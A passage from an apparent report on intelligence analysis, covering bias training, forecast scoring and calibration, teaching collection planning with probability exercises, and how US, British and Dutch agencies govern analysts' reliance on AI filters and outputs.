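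A single session of the game reduced bias scores by at least 32 per cent immediately and by at least 24 per cent two months or more later. The video reduced them less, by at least 19 per cent both times. Few of the other training results include a follow-up as long as two months. However, the participants were not working analysts, and the scores measured bias on test questions. A lower score does not necessarily mean that someone is better informed about an intelligence subject, such as a neighbouring army.

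There is some evidence that the effect carries over to other tasks. In a 2019 study by Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge, business students worked on a case that tempted them to confirm a bad plan. Students who had already had the training were 29 per cent less likely to choose it than those who had not. The students didn't know the case was connected to the training.

Forecasting tournaments come closer to an analyst's job because they involve real events. In one that the US intelligence community sponsored between 2011 and 2015, the Good Judgment Project, a university team, recruited thousands of volunteers to forecast elections, conflicts and the like. It scored them with the Brier score, which in its simplest form is:

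Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80 per cent chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. The team gave some volunteers, chosen at random, less than an hour of training in skills such as looking for comparable past cases, averaging several estimates and reviewing their mistakes. In each of the four years, their scores were between 6 and 11 per cent better than those of untrained volunteers. If untrained volunteers averaged 0.20, trained ones would have averaged about 0.18 or 0.19.

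This gain is modest, but it is in accuracy about real events and came from a short lesson. Practice also helped, separately from the lesson. The volunteers spent their free time forecasting, answered precisely worded questions, and eventually found out whether they were right. An analyst who writes that a government "may face growing pressure" gets no such feedback, because no outcome would show the sentence to be wrong.

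### How Canada scored its own forecasts

Canada has shown that an intelligence agency can measure the accuracy of its routine forecasts. A division of the government's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat had its analysts attach numerical probabilities to the forecasts in their reports. Mandel and Alan Barnes, who had run the division, compared 1,514 of these forecasts with what later happened and published the results in 2014.

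In their forecasts, analysts generally gave high probabilities to events that happened and low ones to events that didn't, and senior analysts did this better than junior ones. The analysts were also well calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities were close to how often the events occurred. Their calibration errors came mainly from underconfidence, especially on harder questions and those that mattered most to policy.

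A trainer who followed the textbooks would probably have warned these analysts about overconfidence and so made their forecasts worse. Without a record of scores, a trainer can't know whether a group is overconfident or underconfident.

Once an agency has a record of forecasts and outcomes, it can correct its analysts' probabilities without retraining anyone. Suppose that, of 100 events a division rated at 80 per cent, 92 happened. The average Brier score is 0.92 × 0.04 + 0.08 × 0.64 = 0.088. If the division had said 92 per cent each time, the score would have been 0.074, about 16 per cent better. Mandel and Barnes found that moving the Canadian forecasts towards 0 or 100 removed much of their underconfidence. The correction doesn't help analysts distinguish events that will happen from those that won't, and it makes the forecasts less accurate if the division has since become bolder or its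 questions harder.

Learning which correction is needed also takes many forecasts. Someone would need about 70 forecasts at the 80 per cent level to have a good chance of distinguishing a true rate of 92 per cent from one of 80. A single analyst might take years to make that many, so pooling a whole division's record is more practical. The Canadian results also lack a comparison group. They show that these analysts forecast well on the questions they chose to answer, but not whether writing down numbers, or knowing that somebody would score them, made the analysts better at forecasting.

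### Correcting and averaging several analysts

Agencies can improve some judgements even without a record of past forecasts. An analyst might give probabilities of 20, 30, 40 and 30 per cent to four hypotheses, exactly one of which must be true. These add up to 120 per cent, but they should add up to 100. Mandel and colleagues replaced such answers with the nearest set that adds up to 100, in this case 15, 25, 35 and 25. In the tribe experiment, this correction reduced the analysts' average error from 23 points to 15. Averaging all 50 corrected sets reduced it to 9, a total reduction of 61 per cent.

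That figure overstates the method's benefit, because much of the gain would have occurred even if the analysts had known nothing. Correcting and averaging a large number of random answers gives about 25 per cent for each tribe, with an error of about 13 points. But averaging also improved the order in which the analysts ranked the tribes, which it could not do for random answers, so the analysts did know something that their individual answers obscured.

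The method is practical because it needs only a few people. The error fell significantly when the group grew from one analyst to two and from two to three, but no single addition after that made a significant difference. Most agencies instead have one analyst write a draft and others review it. Mandel and colleagues would add separate estimates to this process. Analysts should give their estimates before any discussion, because an analyst who has heard a senior colleague's figure is likely to move towards it.

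Forcing the probabilities of listed explanations to add up to 100 per cent is risky if the list is incomplete. If the list contains only attack, exercise and bluff, but the true explanation is a flood evacuation, the correction divides the evacuation's probability among three wrong answers. The list needs a "something else" entry to hold that probability.

The US intelligence community has gone further with a classified prediction market, in which analysts forecast events and can see the combined forecast. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner reported in 2018 that the market's forecasts were substantially more accurate than those in conventional intelligence reports on the same questions. Mandel, although he favours such methods, argued a year later that it was too soon to tell whether the market was more accurate. The reports had mostly expressed probabilities in words, so readers had to estimate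 the numbers the analysts meant, and some of the measured error may have come from those estimates. An agency could remove that doubt by having analysts record numerical probabilities when they write their reports.

Averaging analysts' estimates reduces only the errors they don't share. Suppose each estimate is typically off by 15 points for reasons particular to that analyst, and by another 10 because everyone has read the same misleading reports. The typical error is √(15² + 10²), or about 18 points, for one analyst, about 13 for the average of three, and still just over 10 for the average of 50. If the triage filter has dropped the report that would have corrected the shared error, adding analysts only brings the average closer to the same wrong number.

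## How to teach collection planning as a judgement

If a filter or a broken sensor has kept a report from every analyst, someone has to notice the gap, and a collection manager has to decide whether it is worth filling. A course can prepare collection managers for that decision in two ways.

Suppose two students plan collection for the river example. One has learned to operate the tasking system, the software that sends requests to the units that own the sensors. This student enters the rail yard's location and the hours of darkness, checks that no sensor has two jobs at once, and fills in a matrix of who collects what and when. An instructor can mark the result in minutes.

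The other student has learned to ask what would change the commander's decision, what each source could show, and what it would mean if a source reported nothing. The commander should move the brigade if the probability of attack is above 0.2, and it now stands at 0.3. With the error rates used earlier to compare the drone and the signals unit, this student's plan looks like this:

| | Drone | Signals unit |
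|---|---|---|
| What it could show | Bridging trucks in the yard | Dispatchers arranging to move heavy equipment |
| Result that would change the decision | No detections | No detections |
| Probability of attack after that result, if the sensor was working | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| The same, if it was not working | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| How the staff will know it was working | Time-stamped images of the whole yard | A log of the hours when it could hear the dispatchers |
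| Advice if nothing arrives in time | Move the brigade | Move the brigade |

An ordinary collection matrix lists a drone flight on Tuesday night but not what the commander will do if the drone finds nothing. A staff could add rows for such decisions to the matrix it already uses.

### What the US Army taught in 2020

Real courses mix the two approaches. The July–September 2020 issue of the US Army's Military Intelligence Professional Bulletin describes several, mostly in the words of people who ran the training or supervised its graduates. The courses may have changed, especially since the Army published a new collection manual the following year.

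Captain Julie Cordes managed the Army's main development programme for collection managers. Its core was five courses: the Army's Information Collection Planner Course, three Defense Intelligence Agency courses on national capabilities and collection management, and an advanced course for intelligence staff. Students then took the agency's certification exam, studied the region and adversary that mattered to their next unit, and joined large simulated battles called warfighter exercises. Cordes lists critical thinking among the skills the core courses should teach, along with tasking and synchronising sensors. She does not report how much time each skill received or whether graduates made better plans. Some earlier graduates had never served as collection managers, although the programme was meant to prepare them for that job.

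Brigades had no dedicated post for a collection manager. Chet Brown, who led the lessons-learned branch at the Army's intelligence school, writes in the same issue that the job had tended to go to the newest lieutenant. He welcomed a move towards giving it to graduates of the planner course, which taught what sensors can do and had students apply the principles in practical exercises. In many of the units he observed, the collection matrix was a colour-coded spreadsheet "depicting who is doing what and when". Brown summarises the job as starting with the commander's decision, working out what the commander needs to know to make it, and then providing the answer.

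Chief Warrant Officer David Bassili calls collection planning an art that takes more than systematic instructions. He thought most mid-career officers and sergeants had little practical experience of planning collection against the kind of enemy they were now training to fight. During two decades of counter-insurgency, they had grown used to near-constant surveillance that could respond at once. When a camera is always overhead, analysts who see nothing on a road can usually conclude that it is empty, but that conclusion is less safe against an enemy that can shoot down drones and jam signals, because the road may not have been under observation.

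Large exercises did not necessarily correct this habit, because students who never run short of sensors get little practice in choosing between them. Major Christopher Thornton reports that staffs in warfighter exercises typically had 24-hour coverage from several types of aircraft, which he thought they were unlikely to get in a war against an equal.

### Why students need the tools as well

Students who can't request a drone flight are no use to a commander, even if they can explain its value. Brown describes collectors who were sent away from their assigned position, or fired on by their own side, because they had not coordinated with the unit already there. A checklist might have prevented that, though good reasoning about probabilities would not have. The Army's 2020 draft of its new manual included an appendix of checklists.

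Planners also need to know the equipment to put numbers on their judgements. Thornton advises staffs to fly drones as high as practicable and to one side of the area of interest, which makes them harder to shoot down and hides what they are watching. But height can reduce the quality of the video, and a planner who doesn't know about that trade-off can't estimate how many trucks the drone will miss. Brown also wants collection managers to know how terrain, vegetation and the time of day affect each sensor.

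Tool training is also quicker to test, because a request either reaches the right unit or doesn't, and a certification exam has correct answers. Marking the reasoning behind a plan takes longer, and two experienced examiners may disagree about it. An agency that must fill a post next month has good reason to teach the tools first, but it would be wrong to treat a pass in the tools as evidence that the student can also decide what to collect.

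### Reading "no detections"

A short exercise can test the difference. The instructor gives students the river example and lets them use only the signals unit, which detects 60 per cent of real preparations and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of quiet periods. In the morning the display shows "no detections", and the students must advise the commander.

If the unit was listening, they can count cases. Of 1,000 such situations, 300 involve preparation for an attack, and the unit misses 120 of them. It also reports nothing in 665 of the 700 quiet ones. That makes 785 cases with no report, and an attack is coming in 120 of them, or about 15 per cent. This is below the commander's threshold of 20 per cent, so the brigade should stay where it is.

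The instructor then reveals that the display also reads "no detections" when the receiver is switched off, and that before looking at the display there was an even chance that it had been off all night. Of 2,000 situations, the receiver is on in 1,000, which give the same 120 attacks and 665 quiet periods. It is off in the other 1,000, and all 300 attacks and 700 quiet periods produce an empty display. Altogether:

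P(preparation | no detections) = (120 + 300) / (120 + 300 + 665 + 700) = 420 / 1,785 ≈ 0.24

The commander should now move the brigade. The display and the sensor's error rates are the same, but the advice has reversed because the student can't be sure that the sensor looked.

Some students will take the midpoint of 0.15 and 0.30, which is about 0.23. This figure is slightly wrong, although it leads to the right advice. A working receiver would sometimes have raised a flag, so an empty display is weak evidence that the receiver was off. It lowers the chance that the receiver was on from 50 per cent to 44.

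A better student will ask to telephone the signals unit. The brigade can stay if the receiver was on, but if it was off, the probability is still 0.30 and the brigade should move. On the scale where moving the brigade is a loss of 20, the call is worth about 2.1. The signals unit's whole value in the earlier comparison was 3.7, so asking whether its receiver was on is worth more than half as much. The call has some value whenever there is any doubt about the receiver. Even if the chance that it was off had been below about 27 per cent, and the student would have advised leaving the brigade in place without calling, learning that the receiver was off would reverse that advice.

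The instructor can make the problem harder by letting the enemy cause the failure. Suppose the neighbour jams the receiver in 80 per cent of real preparations, while ordinary faults disable it in 20 per cent of quiet periods. An empty display then lowers the probability of attack only to 0.28. If the student calls and learns that the receiver was out of action, the probability rises to 0.63, because outages are now more common during preparations than in quiet periods.

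Brown's article describes a real case in which a platoon sent a vehicle-mounted collection system by rail to the Army's National Training Center but left a critical cable at home. The system could not detect the opposing force's activity, the commander missed a decision point, and the opposing force succeeded. Brown blames the unit's leaders for not inspecting the equipment, but adds that the collection manager can track whether each system works.

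### What players ask for and what they believe

Even experienced people don't always ask for the most useful information. *Risk Game* (Jousselme, Pallotta and Locke, 2018) describes an exercise at a NATO research centre in Italy in which 32 experts in maritime surveillance played an officer who had lost track of a foreign fishing vessel. The missing vessel could be either of two on the officer's map. If it was Vessel A, which was in the officer's own area, it had crossed a border without permission and might be a threat. Vessel B was still in foreign waters.

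Players could turn over up to 26 information cards. For each one, they chose a vessel, a source (such as a radar operator or a cargo ship's captain) and an attribute (location, heading, speed, type or size). Dice then determined whether the card was true or false, precise or vague, and certain or uncertain. The chance of a false card was about one in three. After each card, players rated how strongly they believed each vessel was the missing one. They could stop at any time and decide whether to send a patrol aircraft.

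Most players (81 per cent) asked for location first, and none asked for size first. Yet the two fishing vessels differed mainly in length and width, and players already had a rough position for each. The location cards didn't help to tell the vessels apart in this scenario, although location is natural to ask about because a vessel can't travel far in an hour. Location cards still changed players' minds about as often as size cards did. Players also seemed especially likely to switch when a source stated information with certainty, even though the dice could make such a statement false. A display that reads "no detections" appears just as certain.

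Players who ended up favouring the wrong vessel had drawn a higher share of false cards. Dice set the quality of each card, so it is reasonable to attribute the error more to the cards than to the players, although the groups were small.

Three-quarters of the players sent the aircraft, which was correct because the missing vessel was A, but this is weak evidence that they reasoned well. The harbour was on a raised alert, which favoured sending the aircraft, and a player who sent it without turning over any cards would also have been right. Some players strongly believed the missing vessel was B but sent the aircraft anyway because they did not want to miss a threat. The commander who moves a brigade at a 24 per cent risk reasons the same way.

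Jousselme and colleagues built the game to study how experts reason, so it does not show whether playing it improves anyone's judgement. A teacher who borrowed it should attach a penalty to taking each card, since players could take all 26 without one. The belief scale would also need to be finer, because its steps of 0.2 were too coarse to separate 0.15 from 0.24.

A related game tests how people weigh a source. In *A Reliability Game for Source Factors and Situational Awareness Experimentation*, de Rosa, Jousselme and De Gloria (2018) had players place each incoming card on a triangular board, where its position showed how strongly they thought it supported each hypothesis. A game has four rounds of eleven cards, and the rounds differ in what the cards reveal about the type and quality of the source (de Rosa, Jousselme and colleagues, 2019, *Analytical games to support interoperability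 by design*). Information about the source influenced players' assessments. The game does not show whether players gave sources the right weight, because the early analysis was qualitative and the designers wanted the data to improve software that combines reports.

A teacher could find that out by using sources with known error rates. A flag from the drone should triple a student's estimated odds of an attack, and one from the signals unit should multiply them by twelve. A student who moves the card equally far for both has ignored the difference between the sources.

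SCUDHunt makes players share a limited set of sensors, which neither NATO game does. Perla, Markowitz and colleagues (2000) describe the game in *Gaming and Shared Situation Awareness*. Four players search a grid of 25 squares for three hidden missile launchers, using a satellite, aircraft, an agent and other collectors with different coverage and reliability. Each player sees only the results from their own collectors, and any result can be false.

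In the example error table, one sensor reports a launcher in 70 per cent of the squares that contain one and in 10 per cent of empty squares. If the other 22 squares are empty, a report of a launcher is right only 49 per cent of the time. After a report of "nothing significant", there is still a 2 per cent chance that a launcher is there. The game tells players when a collector malfunctioned or abandoned its search. To teach students how to interpret a lack of reports, an instructor could withhold that information until someone asks.

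Six teams played SCUDHunt with different ways of communicating. The players' guesses overlapped more when they could talk or type to one another, and also when they could see everyone's results on a shared map. But overlap measures agreement, so a team that agreed on three wrong squares would score the same as one that found all three launchers. Perla and colleagues recognised this and left the link between agreement and accuracy for later work. In 2002, teams from two US service academies and the Naval War College played the game in another experiment, supported by CNA, the research organisation that helped develop the game. A class of future officers can therefore play it, but that doesn't show that it teaches them to plan collection.

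### A ten-day exercise with a limited budget

A fuller exercise could run the river example over ten simulated days in one afternoon. Before seeing any output, each student writes down probabilities for an attack, a military exercise, a bluff and "something else" that add up to 100 per cent. They also write what they would advise after each possible report, so that they can rule out any collection request whose results would not change their advice.

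Students then receive a budget of, say, 12 points. A drone flight uses four, a night of listening two, and a request for a satellite image six, with an even chance that the satellite's owner refuses. Checking whether a sensor worked uses one. The budget doesn't cover everything, so students have to trade checks against new collection, as a busy staff does.

The instructor plants faults in the tools. The software might label fuel trucks as bridging trucks, or the signals display might read "no detections" after a night when the receiver was off. An allied report might repeat the drone's finding without attribution. Other results arrive late or never. The satellite image might come on day eight, too late for a brigade that needs three days to move, or a flight might be cancelled because of cloud without anyone telling the student.

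Halfway through, the commander reports that another sector has become more dangerous, so moving the brigade would now cause a loss of 40 instead of 20. If the probability of attack is still 0.3, the signals unit becomes more valuable than the drone. Students should revise their plans even though they have learned nothing new about the neighbour, and explain which requests they have dropped and why.

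Some runs should contain no faults, and the neighbour should attack in only about 30 per cent of runs. Including an attack every time would teach students that every warning is real, even if it made a better story. If every display hid a fault, they would learn to distrust tools that usually work. Choosing the faults and attacks at random for each run also prevents one class from passing the answers to the next.

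### Grading what the student knew

An instructor can mark the probabilities simply with the Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and what happened. But the score can mislead after a single run. Suppose one student correctly works out that the probability of attack is 0.24, while another assumes the receiver was on and says 0.15. If there is no attack, the second student gets the better score.

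| | Score if no attack comes | Score if an attack comes |
|---|---|---|
| Student who says 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.58 |
| Student who says 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.72 |

Lower scores are better, so the student who made the mistake gets the better score whenever no attack comes, about three times in four. The correct answer does better on average, but only by 0.008, and an instructor would need several hundred runs to detect that difference reliably from the outcomes.

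In an invented scenario there is a shortcut, because the instructor set the error rates and knows the correct probability. On average, a wrong probability worsens the Brier score by the square of its distance from the correct one:

Average penalty = (stated probability − correct probability)² = (0.15 − 0.24)² ≈ 0.008

The instructor can give this penalty straight away, whether or not an attack comes. It is fair only if students had the information to work out the answer. When a scenario doesn't provide that, the instructor could compare students' figures with a range from several experienced planners who don't know the outcome.

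Instructors should also grade decisions on what the student knew at the time. A student who moves the brigade when the probability of attack is 0.24 has chosen correctly, because leaving it would cause an average loss of 24 and moving it causes a loss of 20. But in about three runs out of four no attack comes and the move looks wasted, so grading by results would usually reward the student who left the brigade where it was. Experienced officers may find this hard to accept, because a commander has to live with the result. But students who are graded on results will learn to copy whatever worked last time.

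The instructor should therefore keep a time-stamped record of what each student had seen, and have each decision marked by someone who doesn't know the outcome. The marker should also consider what the student could have found out. If a student had a point left and didn't check the silent receiver, moving the brigade was right given what the student knew, but the collection plan was still at fault.

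Teachers can mark the choice of sensors separately, by the loss that the plan would avoid on average. If students may use only one sensor and moving the brigade causes a loss of 20, the drone would avoid an average loss of 7.4 and the signals unit 3.7. A student who chose the signals unit therefore gets half marks, even if its report was correct.

### What a trial would measure

Direct trials of collection-planning courses appear to be scarce, so the case for teaching judgement this way rests on the arithmetic, the mistakes that players made in the Risk Game, and more general experiments in which practice with feedback improved people's reasoning. This evidence is enough to justify trying the approach, but not to promise that graduates will plan better.

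A fair trial would give every student the same tool training and then randomly assign each one to an extra day of either tool practice or judgement exercises. If only the judgement group got an extra day, any benefit might come from the added time. The final test should use an unfamiliar setting, such as a port or an epidemic, because students who had spent a day on river crossings would have an unfair advantage with another one. It should also not supply the probabilities in a neat list.

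The main measure should be how much of the available value each student's plan captures within the budget. The trial should also record whether students ask if a silent sensor was working, how far their probabilities are from the correct ones, and whether they revise the plan when the commander's costs change. It should check that they still accept good reports and can still send a valid request. Testing them again after six months would show whether the skill lasts.

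If 40 per cent of the tool-practice group and 70 per cent of the other group asked about the silent sensor, a trial would need about 42 students in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Early cohorts of the programme that Cordes later managed had three officers each, so the Army would have to pool many classes or use a larger course. Following graduates into their jobs would be even harder, because some may never be asked to write a collection plan.

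## How intelligence organisations govern reliance on automated outputs

Whatever analysts learn in a course, the organisation they join sets their deadlines, buys their software and decides what counts as good work. Its rules and habits largely determine whether anyone has time to open the drone's image before accepting the automated label. The United States has published many of its rules, so they are the easiest to examine.

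### What an analyst must do with an automated output

Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) sets the basic standards for US intelligence analysis. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American agencies, issued the current version in 2015 and amended it in 2022. Under the directive, analysts must describe the quality of their sources, data and methods, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. They must also draw on all available information and identify important gaps in it.

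These duties also cover software, although ODNI wrote them before analysts had chatbots. Because software is part of the method, an analyst in the river example who relied on image recognition should write more than "there is no sign of bridging equipment." A better sentence would be "Software found no bridging trucks in images of the whole yard on Tuesday night, but we do not know how often it misses trucks under camouflage."

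ICD 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), sets the rules for AI. Director Avril Haines signed it in January 2025, three days before the change of administration. Staff remain responsible for any analysis or decision that draws on AI, and they must be able to review, challenge and reject the AI's findings "when appropriate". Agencies must audit their AI periodically, register each model and give users a way to report poor performance.

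According to Federal News Network, ODNI signed a separate standard, ICS 206-01, in December 2024 to make analysts' citations of public and commercial data consistent. It includes instructions for citing generative AI and classification models, which sort items into categories. Analysts must also describe whether a source is credible. The standard applies to both all-source analysis and specialist open-source reports.

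| Failure | Rule that bears on it | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst accepts a wrong label | ICD 505: staff stay accountable and can reject the output | How much checking is enough |
| Readers don't know that a claim came from AI | ICD 505: agencies must tell recipients; ICS 206-01: analysts must cite the AI | ICD 505 has exceptions for secrecy and operations; ICS 206-01 covers only public and commercial data |
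| Software gets worse after an update | ICD 505: agencies must test for unexpected changes in performance | How often, which each agency decides |
| A filter drops a relevant report | ICD 203: analysts must identify gaps in their information | Whether anyone must measure what the filter misses |

If the readers of the false report on the Chinese ship had known that its central claim came from a chatbot, one of them might have questioned it sooner. It is unclear whether ODNI's rules required the analyst to tell them. ICD 505 applies to the intelligence community, and this analyst worked for a special operations command. Most of the directive also does not cover free, unmodified tools that anyone can use on the same terms, so whether the analyst had to disclose the chatbot depends partly on which one it was.

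The gap over missed items is more serious because it affects every filter. Under ICD 505, agencies deal with inaccurate outputs partly through feedback from users, who can complain about a wrong label but not about a report they never saw. The directive does not require agencies to look for vital reports that received low scores, although an agency could include missed items in its audits, and one could argue that such a score is itself an inaccurate output. An agency could therefore audit its filter on schedule and know the precision of the queue without any estimate of recall.

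ICD 203 comes closer, but its reference to available information is hard to apply to a triage queue. If the software ranks a report 40,000th, an analyst could still find it with the right search, but probably nobody will. The directive has no test for whether such a report counts as available.

ODNI could fix much of this with a short rule requiring each agency to sample the items its filters reject and display the estimated recall, with its margin of error, at the top of the queue. Sampling for rare items takes weeks of work, as the earlier arithmetic showed, so the rule would have to let agencies pool results over months. Even displaying "recall unknown" would give analysts information that most queues omit.

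### The memorandum of June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It rescinded National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), the Biden administration's policy on AI in national security, along with "associated guidance". That left ICD 505 referring to rules that no longer applied, because ODNI had based the directive's minimum risk-management practices, use restrictions and impact assessments on NSM-25 and a companion framework.

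NSPM-11 does not mention ICD 505, so the duties that don't depend on NSM-25, such as staff accountability and the ability to reject a finding, seem to stand until ODNI changes them. The status of the risk practices is less clear. ICD 505 lets agencies waive them if they report the waiver within three days, but it is not obvious what an agency would be waiving once the practices were gone.

Trump gave officials 90 days, until 3 September, to issue a new policy for governing AI in national security systems. The Director of National Intelligence, working with other officials, had until 3 October to write a joint strategy for managing AI risk, submit standard methods for testing AI, and develop and implement a training curriculum on what AI can and cannot do. Together these come closest to a 2026 framework from the Director.

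The memorandum gives the people writing those test methods little guidance on missed items. It defines reliability as the ability to perform "as required, without failure, under given conditions". A filter that catches 70 per cent of relevant reports could meet that definition if nobody had set a recall requirement. The memorandum also calls for an AI test range for national security uses, if Congress funds it. Testers there could mix known reports into realistic material and count how many each filter found.

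Opinions of the memorandum differ sharply. The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), calls NSM-25 an outdated document that burdened adoption with "ideological mandates". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the text pays only "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy.

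EPIC is right that specific protections disappeared on the day Trump signed, but whether analysts end up with weaker checks depends on the replacements. Trump ordered that the new policy stay close to the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate, and those rules require testing and monitoring for high-impact uses. One provision bars suppliers from materially changing a system that national security staff depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. An agency that has measured its filter's recall needs that protection, because the figure may no longer be accurate after an update.

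DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that Jay Clayton took charge of the White House's AI portfolio in October while serving as Director of National Intelligence. He could use the position to get the new rules finished, but he now also has to lead domestic discussions on technology and the economy.

### Organised doubt in Britain and the Netherlands

UK Defence Intelligence treats analytic failure as a risk to manage. Risk managers usually keep a register that lists each way of failing, with its likelihood, consequences, a control and a named person responsible. For the river example, one entry might be "We report a quiet railway because the receiver was off". The control would be a log of the hours when the receiver worked, and the collection manager would be responsible for it.

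This approach suits triage filters because an officer who has to write down the likelihood that a filter will drop a vital report may discover that nobody has estimated it. As in other organisations, staff can fill in a register once a year and forget it, and it contains only the failures that somebody thought of.

Dutch military intelligence has used a devil's advocate since 2008 to argue against colleagues' conclusions before the service relies on them. The official role makes it safer to object, since nobody can accuse the advocate of disloyalty, but colleagues also know that objecting is part of the job. In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found that people thought less originally in response to a devil's advocate than to someone who really disagreed.

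A devil's advocate who reads the same 170 items as everyone else can challenge how colleagues interpreted them but can't supply what the filter removed. The role would be more useful with the right to search rejected material and ask the collection manager which places nobody had looked at. One small office can do this for only a few reports, so it should probably choose those where errors would be hardest to reverse.

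British government guidance recommends testing AI with analysts in real settings. A laboratory test of a filter measures only the software, so it does not show that analysts stop reading after 400 items, or that they trust a summary more at the end of a night shift. Tests in real settings mainly require analysts' time, and the evaluators need security clearances. Analysts who know they are in a test may also be more careful than usual.

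Introducing the tool in stages would reduce some of these problems. If a service has 20 teams and can train only ten at a time, it could choose the first ten by lot and, for six months, compare how many relevant items each group found and how many wrong outputs it passed on. The service would learn whether the tool had helped, and every team would still get it.

### Talbert's safeguards

Talbert proposes three safeguards for decisions about strikes. He does not develop them for intelligence analysis, but he believes the triage trap can occur there too.

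Talbert's first proposal is that, where staffing allows, the person who finds a target with AI should not be the one who authorises the attack. He notes that American forces mostly do this already for targets that appear at short notice, and that a small unit could use a brief pause or a second check instead. In analysis, the equivalent would be that whoever drafts a key judgement with software does not also release it.

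A second reviewer helps only if that person checks the output carefully. Suppose one reviewer catches 70 per cent of wrong outputs, so 30 per cent get through. If two reviewers are equally careful and work independently, only 9 per cent get through. But if each relaxes because the other is there, and catches only half, 25 per cent get through, just 5 percentage points fewer than with one careful reviewer. Talbert considers "The AI already checked that" one of the most dangerous phrases in an operations centre, and assuming that a desk officer has already checked could do similar damage.

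*Emergent Intelligence* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, proposes that collection, analysis and dissemination should happen at the same time, each adapting to the others. That could save hours when an army is moving. But a second person normally checks the work when it is handed over, and this approach would leave no obvious handover between collector and analyst, or between analyst and reader. A service that adopted it would have to decide where to put those checks.

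Talbert's second proposal is for the system to show its recommendation but hide its confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first judgement. This prevents a figure such as 97 per cent from determining the analyst's judgement before they have looked at the evidence. It is a weaker safeguard than having the analyst answer before seeing any machine advice, because the analyst still sees the recommendation.

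Recording the first judgement would also let an agency measure whether the scores improve analysts' answers. Suppose analysts changed 30 answers after seeing the score. If 24 of those changes corrected mistakes and six introduced new ones, the score would be helping, but if the numbers were reversed, the agency should remove it. The agency could make this comparison only for questions whose answers eventually became known, but it would need no extra work from analysts.

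The third proposal is that whoever authorises a strike must first explain in one sentence why the target meets the criteria at that moment. If they cannot, the authorisation pauses. In Minab, a hurried officer could have written that the database listed the building as part of a naval facility, which was true and would have changed nothing. The rule would work better if the sentence also had to give the date and origin of the newest evidence, because the officer would then at least have to look for a date.

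Talbert acknowledges that separating roles takes staff and time, that people under pressure will find workarounds, and that a compulsory sentence can become a formality. He would relax some safeguards for missile defence, where seconds matter. He also notes that if it takes five clicks to question a target and one to approve it, people will mostly approve. Making the two equally easy may be his least burdensome suggestion, since it needs no extra staff and delays only those who want to object.

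### When managers count output and not doubt

Checks can also weaken gradually without anyone deciding to remove them. In *Judgment Under tempo*, a 2026 essay in *Studies in Intelligence*, Edmondson, a senior analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, argues that digital platforms that reward speed and easily readable output make it harder over time for analysts to seek a deeper understanding or hold back from a conclusion. This rarely causes an immediate error, so managers get little warning.

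Suppose software summarises each of the 170 items a day in the stricter triage queue, and 3 per cent of the summaries contain a serious error. One analyst reads only the summaries, at two minutes each, and finishes in 340 minutes but passes on about five errors. A second opens every original, at five minutes each, and passes on almost none, but after 400 minutes has read only 80 items, leaving 90 unread.

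A third analyst opens the originals of the 20 items that could change a decision and reads summaries of the other 150. This also takes 400 minutes and covers the whole queue, and it is probably the best use of the day. But a manager who sees only the number of items closed will see 170 for both the first and third analysts, though the third took an hour longer. If promotion depends on that number, the third analyst will soon stop opening originals.

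Edmondson wants analysts to make what he calls their "posture choice" explicit. A platform could apply this by having them mark each item as a quick read or a full check. The manager would then see what the extra time spent on a full check had achieved, and readers would know which kind of reading a judgement rested on.

Judging analysts by how often they challenge the software can go wrong as easily as judging them by how much they produce, because an analyst whose bonus depends on challenges will object over trifles. It would be better to have a colleague re-examine a sample of both accepted and rejected outputs and grade each decision, as an instructor should, on what the analyst knew at the time.

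Talbert thinks career risk and commanders' attitudes influence behaviour as strongly as software design does, and that speed will keep taking priority as long as every measure rewards it. The rush to supply targets before the Minab strike may be an example.

Political pressure can make it even riskier for analysts to express doubt. Curlee (2026) argues in *What They Want to Hear* that US intelligence staff are learning from a campaign of firings and revoked security clearances that only silence will protect their jobs. She is writing about politicisation rather than software, but an analyst who is afraid to contradict a minister will not find it easier to reject the findings of a tool that the minister's office has promoted, whatever ICD 505 says about doing so.

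Silence matters because policymakers who delegate their sense-making, as Martin describes, usually cannot tell whether a judgement has been checked unless the analyst tells them.

### The case for moving faster

In *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*, DiMolfetta (2026) quotes CIA Director Ratcliffe as saying in June, "We have to move fast. We have to be aggressive." Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes a growing view in the White House that security agencies are adopting advanced AI too slowly while rivals such as China try to build their own versions. Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, agrees in *Software-Defined Intelligence*, writing that without change the agencies could become obsolete before they realise it.

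Delaying the use of a filter can leave relevant material unread. In the earlier example, 100,000 items arrive each day and 100 are relevant. A team that read 400 of them at random would find one relevant item every two or three days. Real teams search by keyword and know their subject, so they might find 40 a day. A filter that catches 70 would still miss 30, but counting only those misses overlooks the 60 that the team was already missing.

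Testing before release therefore means missing relevant items in the meantime. Suppose three months of tests would improve the filter so that it caught 80 relevant items a day instead of 70. While the team waits, it loses 30 items a day for 90 days, a total of 2,700. Afterwards it gains ten a day, so it needs 270 days of use to make up the loss, which it never gets if the agency replaces the model every six months.

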